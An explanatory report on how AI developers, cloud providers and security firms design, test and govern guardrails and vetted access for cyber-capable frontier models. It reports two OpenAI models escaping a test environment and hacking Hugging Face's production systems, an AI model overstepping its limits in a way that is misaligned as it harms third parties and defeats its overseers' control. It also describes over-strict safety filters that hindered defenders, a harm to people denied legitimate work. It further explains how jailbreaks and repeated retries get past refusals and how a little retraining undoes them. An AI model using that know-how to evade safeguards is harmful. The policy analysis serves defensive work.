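# How AI companies, cloud providers and security firms jointly develop guardrails for new AI models, and who governs that work

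## What guardrails are and who works on them before a model is released

A guardrail, or safeguard, is any measure that limits what an artificial intelligence (AI) model will do, who may use it, or for what purposes. The companies that train the most capable models, called frontier models, design most of these limits themselves. Anthropic does this for Claude, OpenAI for GPT and Google for Gemini. For years they worked largely in-house, with some outside testing. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws at expert level, and gave it first to selected organisations through its Project Glasswing. Since then, cloud providers, security firms, rival developers and government testers have become much more involved in setting and testing the limits on new models before public release. Most of this cooperation is voluntary, and the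 developer usually makes the final decision.

### Four layers of guardrail

Developers put several guardrails on the same model because different kinds fail in different ways. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by large AI developers, listed its members' methods and the known weaknesses of each.

The innermost layer is training the model to refuse harmful requests. After its first training, on a large amount of text, a model has no habit of refusing anything. The developer's staff therefore write sample answers for it to imitate, including refusals. Then people compare pairs of the model's answers, or a second AI system compares them against written principles, and the developer uses these preferences to train the model further. As a result, a chatbot declines when someone asks it how to build a bomb. But this training changes the model's behavior without removing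 its abilities, and the Forum warns that a few dozen harmful examples in later training can be enough to undo it.

Developers rely more on guardrails added around a finished model than on removing dangerous knowledge from the model itself. They can filter that knowledge out of the training text, and researchers have tried to make finished models "unlearn" it. But a model learns something about attacking networks from the same text that teaches it to defend them, so removing all such text would make it of little use to security engineers. A model can also infer the filtered information from harmless material, and modest retraining can restore unlearned skills.

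A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks the requests sent to a model and the model's answers, and blocks or flags those it classifies as harmful. If a user asks for a program that locks a stranger's files for ransom, the classifier can stop the exchange even if the main model would have complied. Anthropic runs such classifiers alongside Claude Fable 5, a model open to the general public, and says they target dangerous "or potentially dangerous" uses in cybersecurity. Because they also target potentially dangerous uses, the classifiers block some harmless requests.

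Access controls determine which users can use which of a model's abilities. An anonymous account might get a model that refuses to probe networks, while a hospital's security team that has verified its identity might get one that will look for vulnerabilities in the hospital's own systems. Staged release is a form of access control in which a few vetted users get a model before everyone else.

Monitoring after the fact is the outermost layer. The developer reviews usage records, finds an account whose requests add up to an attack, and closes it. The Forum groups monitoring with classifiers under "detection and intervention", but a classifier can stop an answer before it reaches the user, while monitoring comes later, when the harm may already have happened. Its advantage is that it can detect a pattern across hundreds of requests that each looked innocent.

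Classifiers, access controls and monitoring work only when the developer, or a cloud company acting for it, runs the model on its own machines. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anybody can run it without these safeguards. Only the refusal training remains, and *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the group Tech Against Terrorism in Homeland Security News Wire, describes guardrails as "probably removable for all open-weight models". Joint work on guardrails before release therefore mostly involves closed models.

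A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its guardrails should have blocked. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* also requires the technique to be reproducible, so a one-off success doesn't count. Developers look for jailbreaks with the help of red teams, staff or outside testers who attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Many developers also pay people who report flaws. Developers test guardrails one at a time to locate the weak part, and then all together, because parts that work alone can fail in combination.

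### Why cybersecurity became the main case

A new model needs new guardrails when its abilities pass the level at which the developer's existing ones suffice. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges on severe risks. The lasting result is the frontier AI framework, a document in which a developer names the severe risks it watches for, sets the level of ability at which a model could enable serious harm, and promises to test for that level and add safeguards once a model reaches it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member firm has published such a framework and lists advanced cyber threats in it. The developer sets the threshold, runs the test and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which is a large part of why outsiders want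 to be involved.

Anthropic's Mythos class is the main example. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a US House subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, which tests whether an AI system can find and exploit vulnerabilities by itself. A version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also solved a complex practice network built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body.

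Meserole nevertheless denied that there had been a sudden jump. In early 2025, researchers had forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos then scored 93%. These figures fit a jump of 13 points within a few months about as well as they fit a steady climb, because the forecast falls between the two scores. A software engineering test is also at best indirect evidence about hacking. His other evidence is more relevant. In 2025, researchers at Berkeley used that year's models to find 15 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and Google's Big Sleep system found about 20. The dispute matters less for guardrails than it seems to, because steady improvement also eventually takes a model past a fixed threshold, after which the old limits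 are no longer enough.

Cybersecurity is difficult because of dual use, meaning that the same ability serves attackers and defenders. A system that finds an unknown flaw in widely used software helps whoever gets the finding first, whether that is the maintainer who can repair it or a criminal who can use it to break in. Biology has the same problem, as the Forum's example of research on pathogens and vaccines shows. In cybersecurity, however, attackers were already using the models' abilities. Meserole told the subcommittee that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents in their operations, and that unskilled criminals were selling AI-written ransomware. Water companies, hospitals and local governments with weak defences may become worth attacking once the labour costs almost nothing.

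Guardrails that block too much can also do harm. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model to repel the attack because the safety filters on closed American models hindered the defenders.

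### Who brings what

The developer has the model, the records of its use and the power to retrain it, and it knows best what the model can do. But it also loses money every week it delays a release, so its own assessment of its guardrails is less trustworthy than an outsider's.

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google host models and resell them to business customers, often ones the developer does not deal with directly. They can check who those customers are and enforce limits where the model runs. They also have large security staffs. Hart Rossman, a vice-president for security at Amazon Web Services, said that Amazon had contributed to the Forum's jailbreak ratings. All three companies also train their own models, so they may host and test a developer's models while competing with that developer.

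Security firms know what attackers can already do without the new model. This knowledge is essential for judging a jailbreak, because one that gives an attacker nothing beyond the tools already on sale adds little danger. These firms can also use a strong model to improve their customers' defences. Anthropic turned to its Glasswing partners for a first draft of a scale of jailbreak severity.

Government testers have knowledge of threats that companies lack, some of it classified, and they have no product to sell. The US government's tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. *Guardrails Under Test* says CAISI's agreements with the major developers cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and that other kinds of help a model could give terrorists may go untested. An executive order of June 2, 2026 told US agencies to set up a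 voluntary review of models before release and a classified process for measuring their cyber abilities.

Independent evaluators can compare different companies' guardrails, which developers seldom do. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which FAR.AI published in July 2026, compares four frontier models using the same attacks under the same conditions. It reports hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest models and none in the two strongest. The strongest models may still have jailbreaks that these attacks missed, but a gap that wide is hard to attribute to chance. Evaluators' independence also has limits. Gray Swan (2026), a testing company with a community of more than 23,000 red-teamers, does private evaluations for AI developers and on December 1 launched a public tracker of hazards in their models. It pays for the public tests itself, keeps editorial control and publishes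 a conflict-of-interest policy, but the developers are still its customers.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and Meserole named the same six members in June 2026. No Chinese developer belongs to it. The Forum's announcement of its jailbreak ratings in the autumn of 2026 included statements of support from every member except Meta.

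The Frontier Model Forum's mission is to identify good practice and support standards, advance the science of AI safety and security, and share information among industry, government, universities and civil society. Under American tax law it is a 501(c)(6), the category for trade associations, though its *Our mission* page rules out lobbying. Member firms fund it through fees, and their representatives make up its board. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts operating revenue at $3 million in the latest year, up from $2 million, which is very little compared with what its members spend on AI. Four of the six board members named in the report work in policy or global affairs.

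Most of the Frontier Model Forum's demands on firms are conditions for joining. Under the terms in its *Membership*, a firm must show that it can build or deploy frontier models, publicly acknowledge that they pose risks, and publish guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks. It must also support outside research and evaluation, commit to at least three years of funding, and have a safety review that "may lead to the delay or suspension" of a release. The safety review is the condition most closely related to guardrails, but the terms require only that it exist. The terms don't give the Forum the power to inspect a model, fine a member or hold back a release.

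The Frontier Model Forum exerts influence through agreements and documents. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, and Meserole calls that sharing voluntary. The Forum has also helped to allocate more than $10 million in research grants, funded by its founding members and philanthropists. By July 2026 its *Publications* list contained 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. Its jailbreak ratings are still provisional, and the Forum advises against relying on them until it has revised them, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

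### The Coalition for Secure AI

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is larger and more open, and its work is less directly about what a model should refuse. *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* (Adkins and Venables, 2024) announced it for Google on July 18, 2024. The other founders were Amazon, Anthropic, Chainguard, Cisco, Cohere, GenLab, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, PayPal and Wiz. OASIS Open, an international consortium for standards and open-source software, hosts it.

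By February 2026 the Coalition for Secure AI had more than 40 partner organisations. OASIS Open's press release *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026) lists the top tier of sponsors as Meta, EY, Google, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA, PayPal, Snyk, Trend Micro and Zscaler. Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, all founders, are not in that tier, although Akila Srinivasan of Anthropic was co-chairing the technical steering committee with J.R. Rao of IBM in July 2026. According to the coalition's *Mission and Scope* page, each sponsor has one vote on the governing board, which approves official publications. The steering committee advises the board and oversees the technical work. Anyone may contribute, sponsor or not, after signing a licence agreement.

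Its four working groups cover securing the software supply chain of AI systems, preparing defenders, governing security risks and designing AI agents safely. Most of this work protects AI systems from attackers. The group on preparing defenders comes closest to working on guardrails, because it plans to recommend ways to prevent the abuse of public language models.

Axios' *Tech industry teams up to set AI security standards* described the coalition's promise as common, rigorous security standards for every member. The published rules give sponsors votes and contributors a process, but they don't require any company to adopt the results. Heather Adkins of Google told the audience at the launch that "it's not an executive order, it's not a regulation".

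Newer groups have formed since. In May 2026 CoSAI and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology became charter members of MOSAIC, an effort to reconcile competing guidance on AI security, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026). Two months later NVIDIA brought together nearly 40 companies, including Microsoft and Cisco, in an Open Secure AI Alliance for open-source security tools. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were not on its first member list.

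### Main steps from 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 26, 2023 | Four developers launch the Frontier Model Forum |
| May 2024 | Amazon and Meta join the Forum |
| May 2024 | AI companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul |
| July 18, 2024 | Google and 13 other founders launch the Coalition for Secure AI |
| March 28, 2025 | The Forum announces its members' information-sharing agreement |
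| June 30, 2025 | The Forum publishes its report on guardrails and their limits |
| February 13, 2026 | The Forum publishes its report on managing advanced cyber risks |
| April 2026 | Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview to partners through Project Glasswing |
| June 2, 2026 | A US executive order calls for voluntary review of models before release |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 becomes temporarily unavailable |
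| July 2026 | Anthropic proposes a scale of jailbreak severity |
| July 27, 2026 | NVIDIA and partners announce the Open Secure AI Alliance |
| By early November 2026 | The Forum releases version 1.0 of its jailbreak ratings, with comments open to December 21 |
| December 1, 2026 | Gray Swan launches its public Frontier Hazard Tracker |

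## Giving a model to partners first

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, it said it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's staff had spent the previous weeks using the model to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic expected other companies' models to reach this level before long, so it wanted the people who maintain important software to have the model first and repair flaws before attackers found them.

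Giving the model to partners first also gave Anthropic time to develop guardrails strong enough for a public release, which it did not yet have. It planned to test new ones on Claude Opus, a less capable line of models, where a failure would do less damage.

### Choosing the partners

Anthropic named eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. All are American, and most are among the largest organisations in their fields. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for millions of websites, joined by invitation. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes two months of behind-the-scenes lobbying by others who wanted access to the model.

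On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in sectors largely missing from the first group: power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received the model. Each newcomer had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before starting.

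Anthropic's June announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), also explains the company's test for choosing partners. A successful attack on a partner's code had to be potentially catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, but it did not show how it reached that figure. The test measures how far the damage would spread, so it favours organisations whose code many others run. A firm that makes control software for water pumps would pass more easily than a town waterworks that uses the software, even if the waterworks had far weaker defences. This is a reasonable way to ration a scarce tool, because one repair by the software maker protects all its customers, but it also tends to select large companies.

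Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million in usage credits, which give free use of the model valued at Anthropic's own prices and so cost the company less than the same sum in cash. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source groups, with $2.5 million going to two security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

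Partners may use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own core systems. Anthropic expected them to scan code, examine compiled programs without seeing the source, secure the devices on their networks and run penetration tests (simulated attacks made with the system owner's permission). Partners have fairly few obligations in return. They share information and good practice with one another "to the extent they're able", while Anthropic is responsible for reporting publicly. It promised a report within 90 days and published its first results after 45. In the announcement, Anthropic does not ask partners to test the guardrails it would later put on the public version.

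### Different limits for partners and the public

Even so, one partner published evidence about guardrails. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes running Mythos Preview on more than fifty of the company's own code repositories. Anthropic had supplied the model without the extra safeguards it puts on generally available models, which left only the model's own tendency to refuse, and that was inconsistent. In one case the model refused to look for flaws in a project, then complied after an unrelated change to the project's environment, although the code was the same. In another it confirmed several serious memory flaws but then refused to write a demonstration of how an attacker could use them. Repeating a request could also produce a different answer.

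Cloudflare concluded that these refusals were real but too inconsistent to be a complete safety boundary, and that any public model this capable would need further safeguards. It gave a few examples but no refusal rates. The examples are enough to support its conclusion, because if a model's answer to the same task depends on irrelevant details, an attacker can get past its refusals by trying repeatedly.

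On June 9 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Everyone got access to Claude Fable 5, which has safety classifiers that pass requests in areas including cybersecurity to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. For either one, Anthropic charged $10 per million tokens sent to the model and $50 per million it produced, which was 40% of what Mythos Preview had cost. Anthropic said the classifiers activated in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions, and that it had deliberately made them too strict so that it could release the model sooner. Later that month a US government directive temporarily took both models offline.

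The release came surprisingly soon. On May 22, and again on June 2, Anthropic had written that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. A week after the second statement, it called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". The work may have been almost finished when Anthropic made the earlier statements, but Anthropic itself decided when the safeguards were good enough, and the partners' early access did not depend on that decision.

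Since the June release, Anthropic has also kept all traffic from partners and the public on Mythos-class models for 30 days to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train models on this data and to log every time an employee looks at it. Business customers who had arranged for Anthropic to store nothing lost that option by default.

In August Anthropic added an intermediate form of access. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when a user can steer the model directly, so the company began building Mythos 5 into security products that return only a defined result. A customer might receive a list of suggested patches but could not ask the model for an attack program. This kind of access can reach many more organisations, because vetting the vendor matters more than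 vetting each customer. It is less useful to researchers, whose questions rarely fit a fixed form.

### Found, confirmed and repaired

Anthropic said in its May 22 progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

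Apart from Mozilla's figure, there is little information on how many of these flaws the partners repaired. The progress report gives no total, but it says that the latest software release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches and that Microsoft expected its patch counts to keep growing. This suggests that large firms were repairing much more than before, but it doesn't show what share of the 10,000 flaws they repaired.

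Anthropic has published much fuller figures for open-source software, which it scans itself. By May its scans had covered more than 1,000 projects and turned up 23,019 possible flaws, including 6,202 that the model rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly at six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the flaws rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 to be real and 1,094 to be as serious as the model's ratings indicated. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

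Anthropic (2026) has since kept a public dashboard, which also counts finds by its other Claude models. These were the totals for all severities on November 2:

| Stage | Open-source findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged to be real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
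| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of what Anthropic had reported to them. In May, Anthropic said that most of its reports were still recent, since maintainers usually get 90 days before the details become public. It also said that it was probably missing patches that maintainers had made without announcing them. By November, the 90-day period could explain only why the newer reports were unpatched.

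The more important cause is a shortage of people. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Businesses repairing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. A company can assign staff to the job, while many open-source projects depend on volunteers, who were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports.

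Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without having an outside firm check them first, and it warns that some may be false alarms. Firms judged 94% of the findings they checked to be real, but that figure includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers see no reason to fix.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the dashboard with Anthropic's list of individual findings about five months into the project. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the list showed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In 18 cases, someone had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities and has an interest in showing that raw AI findings need sorting.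 Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) later gave some support to Garrity's criticism of the records. Three totals fell between October and November, largely because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates.

Garrity still considers AI tools very valuable for finding flaws, and the evidence supports that. But it supports a much weaker claim about safety than the headline numbers suggest, because attackers can still exploit a flaw that has been found but not repaired.

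### Vetted access at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI was already vetting security researchers before Glasswing's June expansion, and it offered them a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails. On August 10 it reorganised this access under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives defenders OpenAI's general models without the separate system that screens cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model OpenAI trained for security work and to refuse less often.

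OpenAI tested how often each version would carry out advanced requests, such as for a working attack chain or a way around a login. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the same model in Daybreak Blue completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the outer screen in Blue made almost no difference on these requests because the model's refusal training still blocked nearly all of them. Blue users gain more in everyday defensive work, which the test did not cover. Most of the protection disappears for Red users, who get GPT-5.6-Cyber, so preventing misuse there depends heavily on which users OpenAI chooses.

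OpenAI released its next model, GPT-6 Astra, in the same staged way. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) says OpenAI had delayed Astra after it reached critical hacking ability in safety tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with suitable tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On September 3, OpenAI released it to a limited set of business customers, including those in Daybreak. According to Fortune (2026), paying ChatGPT users were to get it "in the coming days", in a version that refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks.

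A few days is too short for anyone to repair much software. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the company also limited the initial release because it needed time to add computing capacity for a very large model. Staged release can serve a developer's practical needs as well as safety, and outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart. Astra's lasting protection came from having separate versions, which kept the strongest cyber abilities with vetted users after the wider release. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that customers disliked even the short wait and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for it.

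Google instead restricted a small, specialised model. In July it offered Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to governments and trusted partners, at first without publishing a price or its selection criteria, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). On September 2 it opened the Fairwind Program, which combines a successor model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, with CodeMender, a tool that writes and checks patches. The program has more than 650 partners, according to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026). The program gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of widely used technology.

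Anthropic's own programme had by then begun to move from invitations to applications. On October 6 Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers and said that Glasswing members would move into the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules in more detail than either rival has published. The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers work such as responding to break-ins and analysing malware. Red Team Access also covers carrying out authorised attacks and writing attack tools. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and flight software, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

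| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak | Google's Fairwind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Individuals and organisations in the lowest tier, organisations only in the other two | Approved individuals and organisations | Governments and vetted organisations |
| Identity checks | Photo ID for individuals and registration details for organisations, with proof of security work in the Red Team tier | Identity verification and legal attestations | Background checks on an organisation's security history and ethical record |
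| Account security | Strong login rules, with staff background checks in the upper tiers | Hardware security keys for individual accounts from September 1 | Login methods that resist phishing |
| Limits on users | 75 people in the Red Team tier and 25 in the Specialized tier | Authorised work only, with monitoring | Internal security teams only, with a record of who uses the model |
| Price | $10 and $50 per million tokens for Mythos 5 at its June launch | None in the August announcement | None published for the July model |

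All three companies forbid partners from simply passing the model on. Anthropic requires separate approval for work on behalf of clients and does not yet approve products that let those clients prompt the model freely. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* bans sharing and resale outright. OpenAI lets selected security firms, including Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco, use its models in their services, but its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says that access to the model itself stays with those firms.

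The programmes are less clear about how a partner loses access. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but the published rules describe no appeal to anyone outside the company. OpenAI announced the Daybreak tiers without terms for withdrawing access, and Google's listed governance rules for Fairwind include no procedure for removing a partner. A security firm that builds its business on one of these models takes a considerable risk by relying on the developer's judgement about access.

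### Reaching the model through a cloud platform

Businesses that use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft face a second gate, and it is less obvious there who enforces the rules.

Anthropic decides who gets cybersecurity access, even when customers use Claude through a cloud provider. A company that uses Google Cloud, for example, first opens an Anthropic account and links its cloud project by running a command that proves the applicant administers the project. Anthropic then checks the organisation and approves or rejects it for a tier. After approval, the company's administrator must turn on the tier for each linked project. Access to the Mythos models takes about five more business days and requires the customer to accept a private offer in the cloud provider's marketplace.

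The cloud provider mainly contributes account records and data. On Google's Agent Platform, the customer must accept an additional safety agreement and turn on data sharing with Anthropic for every model and location it uses. Without that sharing, Anthropic could not see the activity of a customer it had approved. The 30-day retention rule applies on outside platforms for the same reason.

Anthropic's programme normally requires that a person can review activity flagged by the automatic monitors, but Amazon's Bedrock platform doesn't yet support such reviews. Anthropic has therefore closed the programme to most Bedrock customers until a new arrangement is ready that lets them keep the data in storage they control. For now, only organisations that Anthropic has already excused from data retention can apply, so even ordinary customers who are willing to be monitored have to wait.

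The customer's own administrators also limit access by deciding which employees get the reduced guardrails. If a company using Anthropic's developer console exceeds the seat limit for its tier, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic can enforce that rule automatically, but it can't check as easily whether an approved tester had permission to attack a given system. For that, it relies on the organisation's assurances, its records and the monitoring.

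Anthropic sets these rules, and a cloud provider may add its own terms. Google also competes with Anthropic. Applicants to Fairwind go through their Google Cloud account team, so a customer can reach either company's restricted model through the same sales relationship.

### Is the head start worth it?

The case for partner-first release is that defenders get time to repair flaws while few attackers have an equally good tool. The best evidence for it is that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a widely used browser before the public had any version of the model. Nobody has shown how many attacks this prevented, and it would be hard to do so.

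One objection is that the developers are giving an advantage to firms that were already strong. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI the industry's "kingmakers" and pointed out that selective access lets them earn money from abilities they consider too dangerous to sell openly. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which are on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists, compete with security companies that had to wait for access. It is not yet clear whether the two have built products that others can't match. Their advantage has been easier to challenge since October, because firms can now apply under published criteria instead of waiting for an invitation.

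Small maintainers had a weaker deal from the start. Anthropic let them apply for access through a separate open-source programme, but most of them just received a list of faults in their work from Glasswing. The $4 million in donations was small compared with the $100 million in credits. Anthropic seems to have accepted part of this criticism. In August it created a $35 million fund for open-source security that covers patching as well as scanning, though this too is in credits. In October, six months after Apple and Microsoft got the model, individual maintainers became able to apply for Defense Access, with a target of two days for a decision. The patching figures suggest that volunteers lack free time, which neither credits nor access gives them.

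Other countries also waited. The named launch partners were all American, and the June group, though it came from more than 15 countries, left out most of the world. Anthropic replies that many partners make software that foreign hospitals and governments use, so repairs spread across borders. This works for common products but does little for software written for one country's tax office or railways, which no partner has a reason to scan. For the most sensitive tier, a foreign applicant must also pass a review in which the US government takes part.

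The time available may also be short. In June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months. By September Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber had scored 86.2% on CyberGym, a test of spotting flaws in C and C++ code, and SC Media reports that this was higher than Mythos 5's score. In the spring, Cloudflare had noticed that other models found a fair number of the same bugs as Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's main lead was in combining several small flaws into a working attack, which a test of spotting flaws measures less directly.

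The defenders' head start ends when someone releases an equally capable model without effective guardrails, or when attackers steal one or get past its limits. A rival catching up doesn't end it by itself, since Google and OpenAI also restricted their strongest cyber models. Nobody can know in advance when the head start will end, which is a good reason to hurry the repairs, but not to give everyone the unrestricted model now.

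On August 27 OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies called for faster action in an open letter. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) summarised it as a warning that organisations had only months to prepare. The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, tells every organisation to make cyber defence an immediate priority for its leaders. It asks governments to fund the defence of essential services and expand trusted-access programmes faster. It also says AI companies should provide "responsible model access", significant funding and practical help, especially to defenders with small budgets.

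The letter is right that a hospital needs people to install fixes as well as a model to suggest them. But it doesn't commit its signatories to specific amounts of money or deadlines. Several signatories also sell the tools it recommends. The letter doesn't define "responsible", so each developer can keep setting its own conditions.

In November 2026 Axios reported that some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating a stricter option, which was to keep the strongest future models for internal use only. That would remove the risk that a partner misuses a model or lets it leak. But outside defenders would lose the model's help, and another company could still release one just as capable.

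## Deciding which requests to block

Vetted partners may get a model with some of its guardrails removed, while everyone else gets a version that refuses certain requests. To decide which requests to refuse, developers first set a capability threshold in their published framework. When a model reaches it, they list the uses to allow or block.

### Setting the threshold

In its February 2026 report on cyber risks, the Frontier Model Forum found that companies most often base their thresholds on a model's abilities. They could instead use the computing power used to train the model, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, or estimate the risk of harm directly, which nobody can yet do reliably. For cyberattacks, the thresholds usually depend on whether the model could help someone with little expertise carry out a sophisticated attack, and whether it could carry out a whole attack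 without human help. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker, as a major warning sign.

The Forum compared its members' thresholds as they stood in January 2026:

| Company | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Material help, beyond public research and tools, that lets a moderately skilled person discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation |
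| Anthropic | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network; automated exploitation of critical unknown flaws before defenders can patch them; widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud |
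| Microsoft | Four levels; "high" means meaningful help to a person of low to medium skill with highly disruptive attacks |
| OpenAI | "High" means removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks; "Critical" includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help |

The companies consider different attackers. Amazon considers a person with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, while Microsoft's top level covers both beginners and well-funded experts. Most frameworks leave out highly skilled groups such as state hackers, although the Forum points out that these groups may be able to do the most harm. The companies also use different baselines. Amazon counts only the help a model gives beyond what is already public, so as public tools improve, a model must be more capable to cross Amazon's threshold. OpenAI's two levels describe what the model can do,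 regardless of what other tools are available.

Several thresholds depend on words such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", which the Forum concedes have no agreed meaning. Each developer therefore has to judge how much help is too much, and outsiders can't easily compare the results. The companies also don't agree on what counts as a well-protected target.

OpenAI's wording is among the most specific, but applying it to GPT-6 Astra still required judgement. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met its Critical level. By September 1, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had concluded that Astra did. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains evidence on both sides. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra took 29 hours to break out of a widely used browser, in a build that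 turned out to lack some protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. The outside security lab Irregular found that Astra could solve 86 of its 226 hacking challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation of Irregular's result, which could also have been used to argue that Astra was still at the High level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for a model at the High level, and also during development for one at the Critical level. OpenAI therefore paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules.

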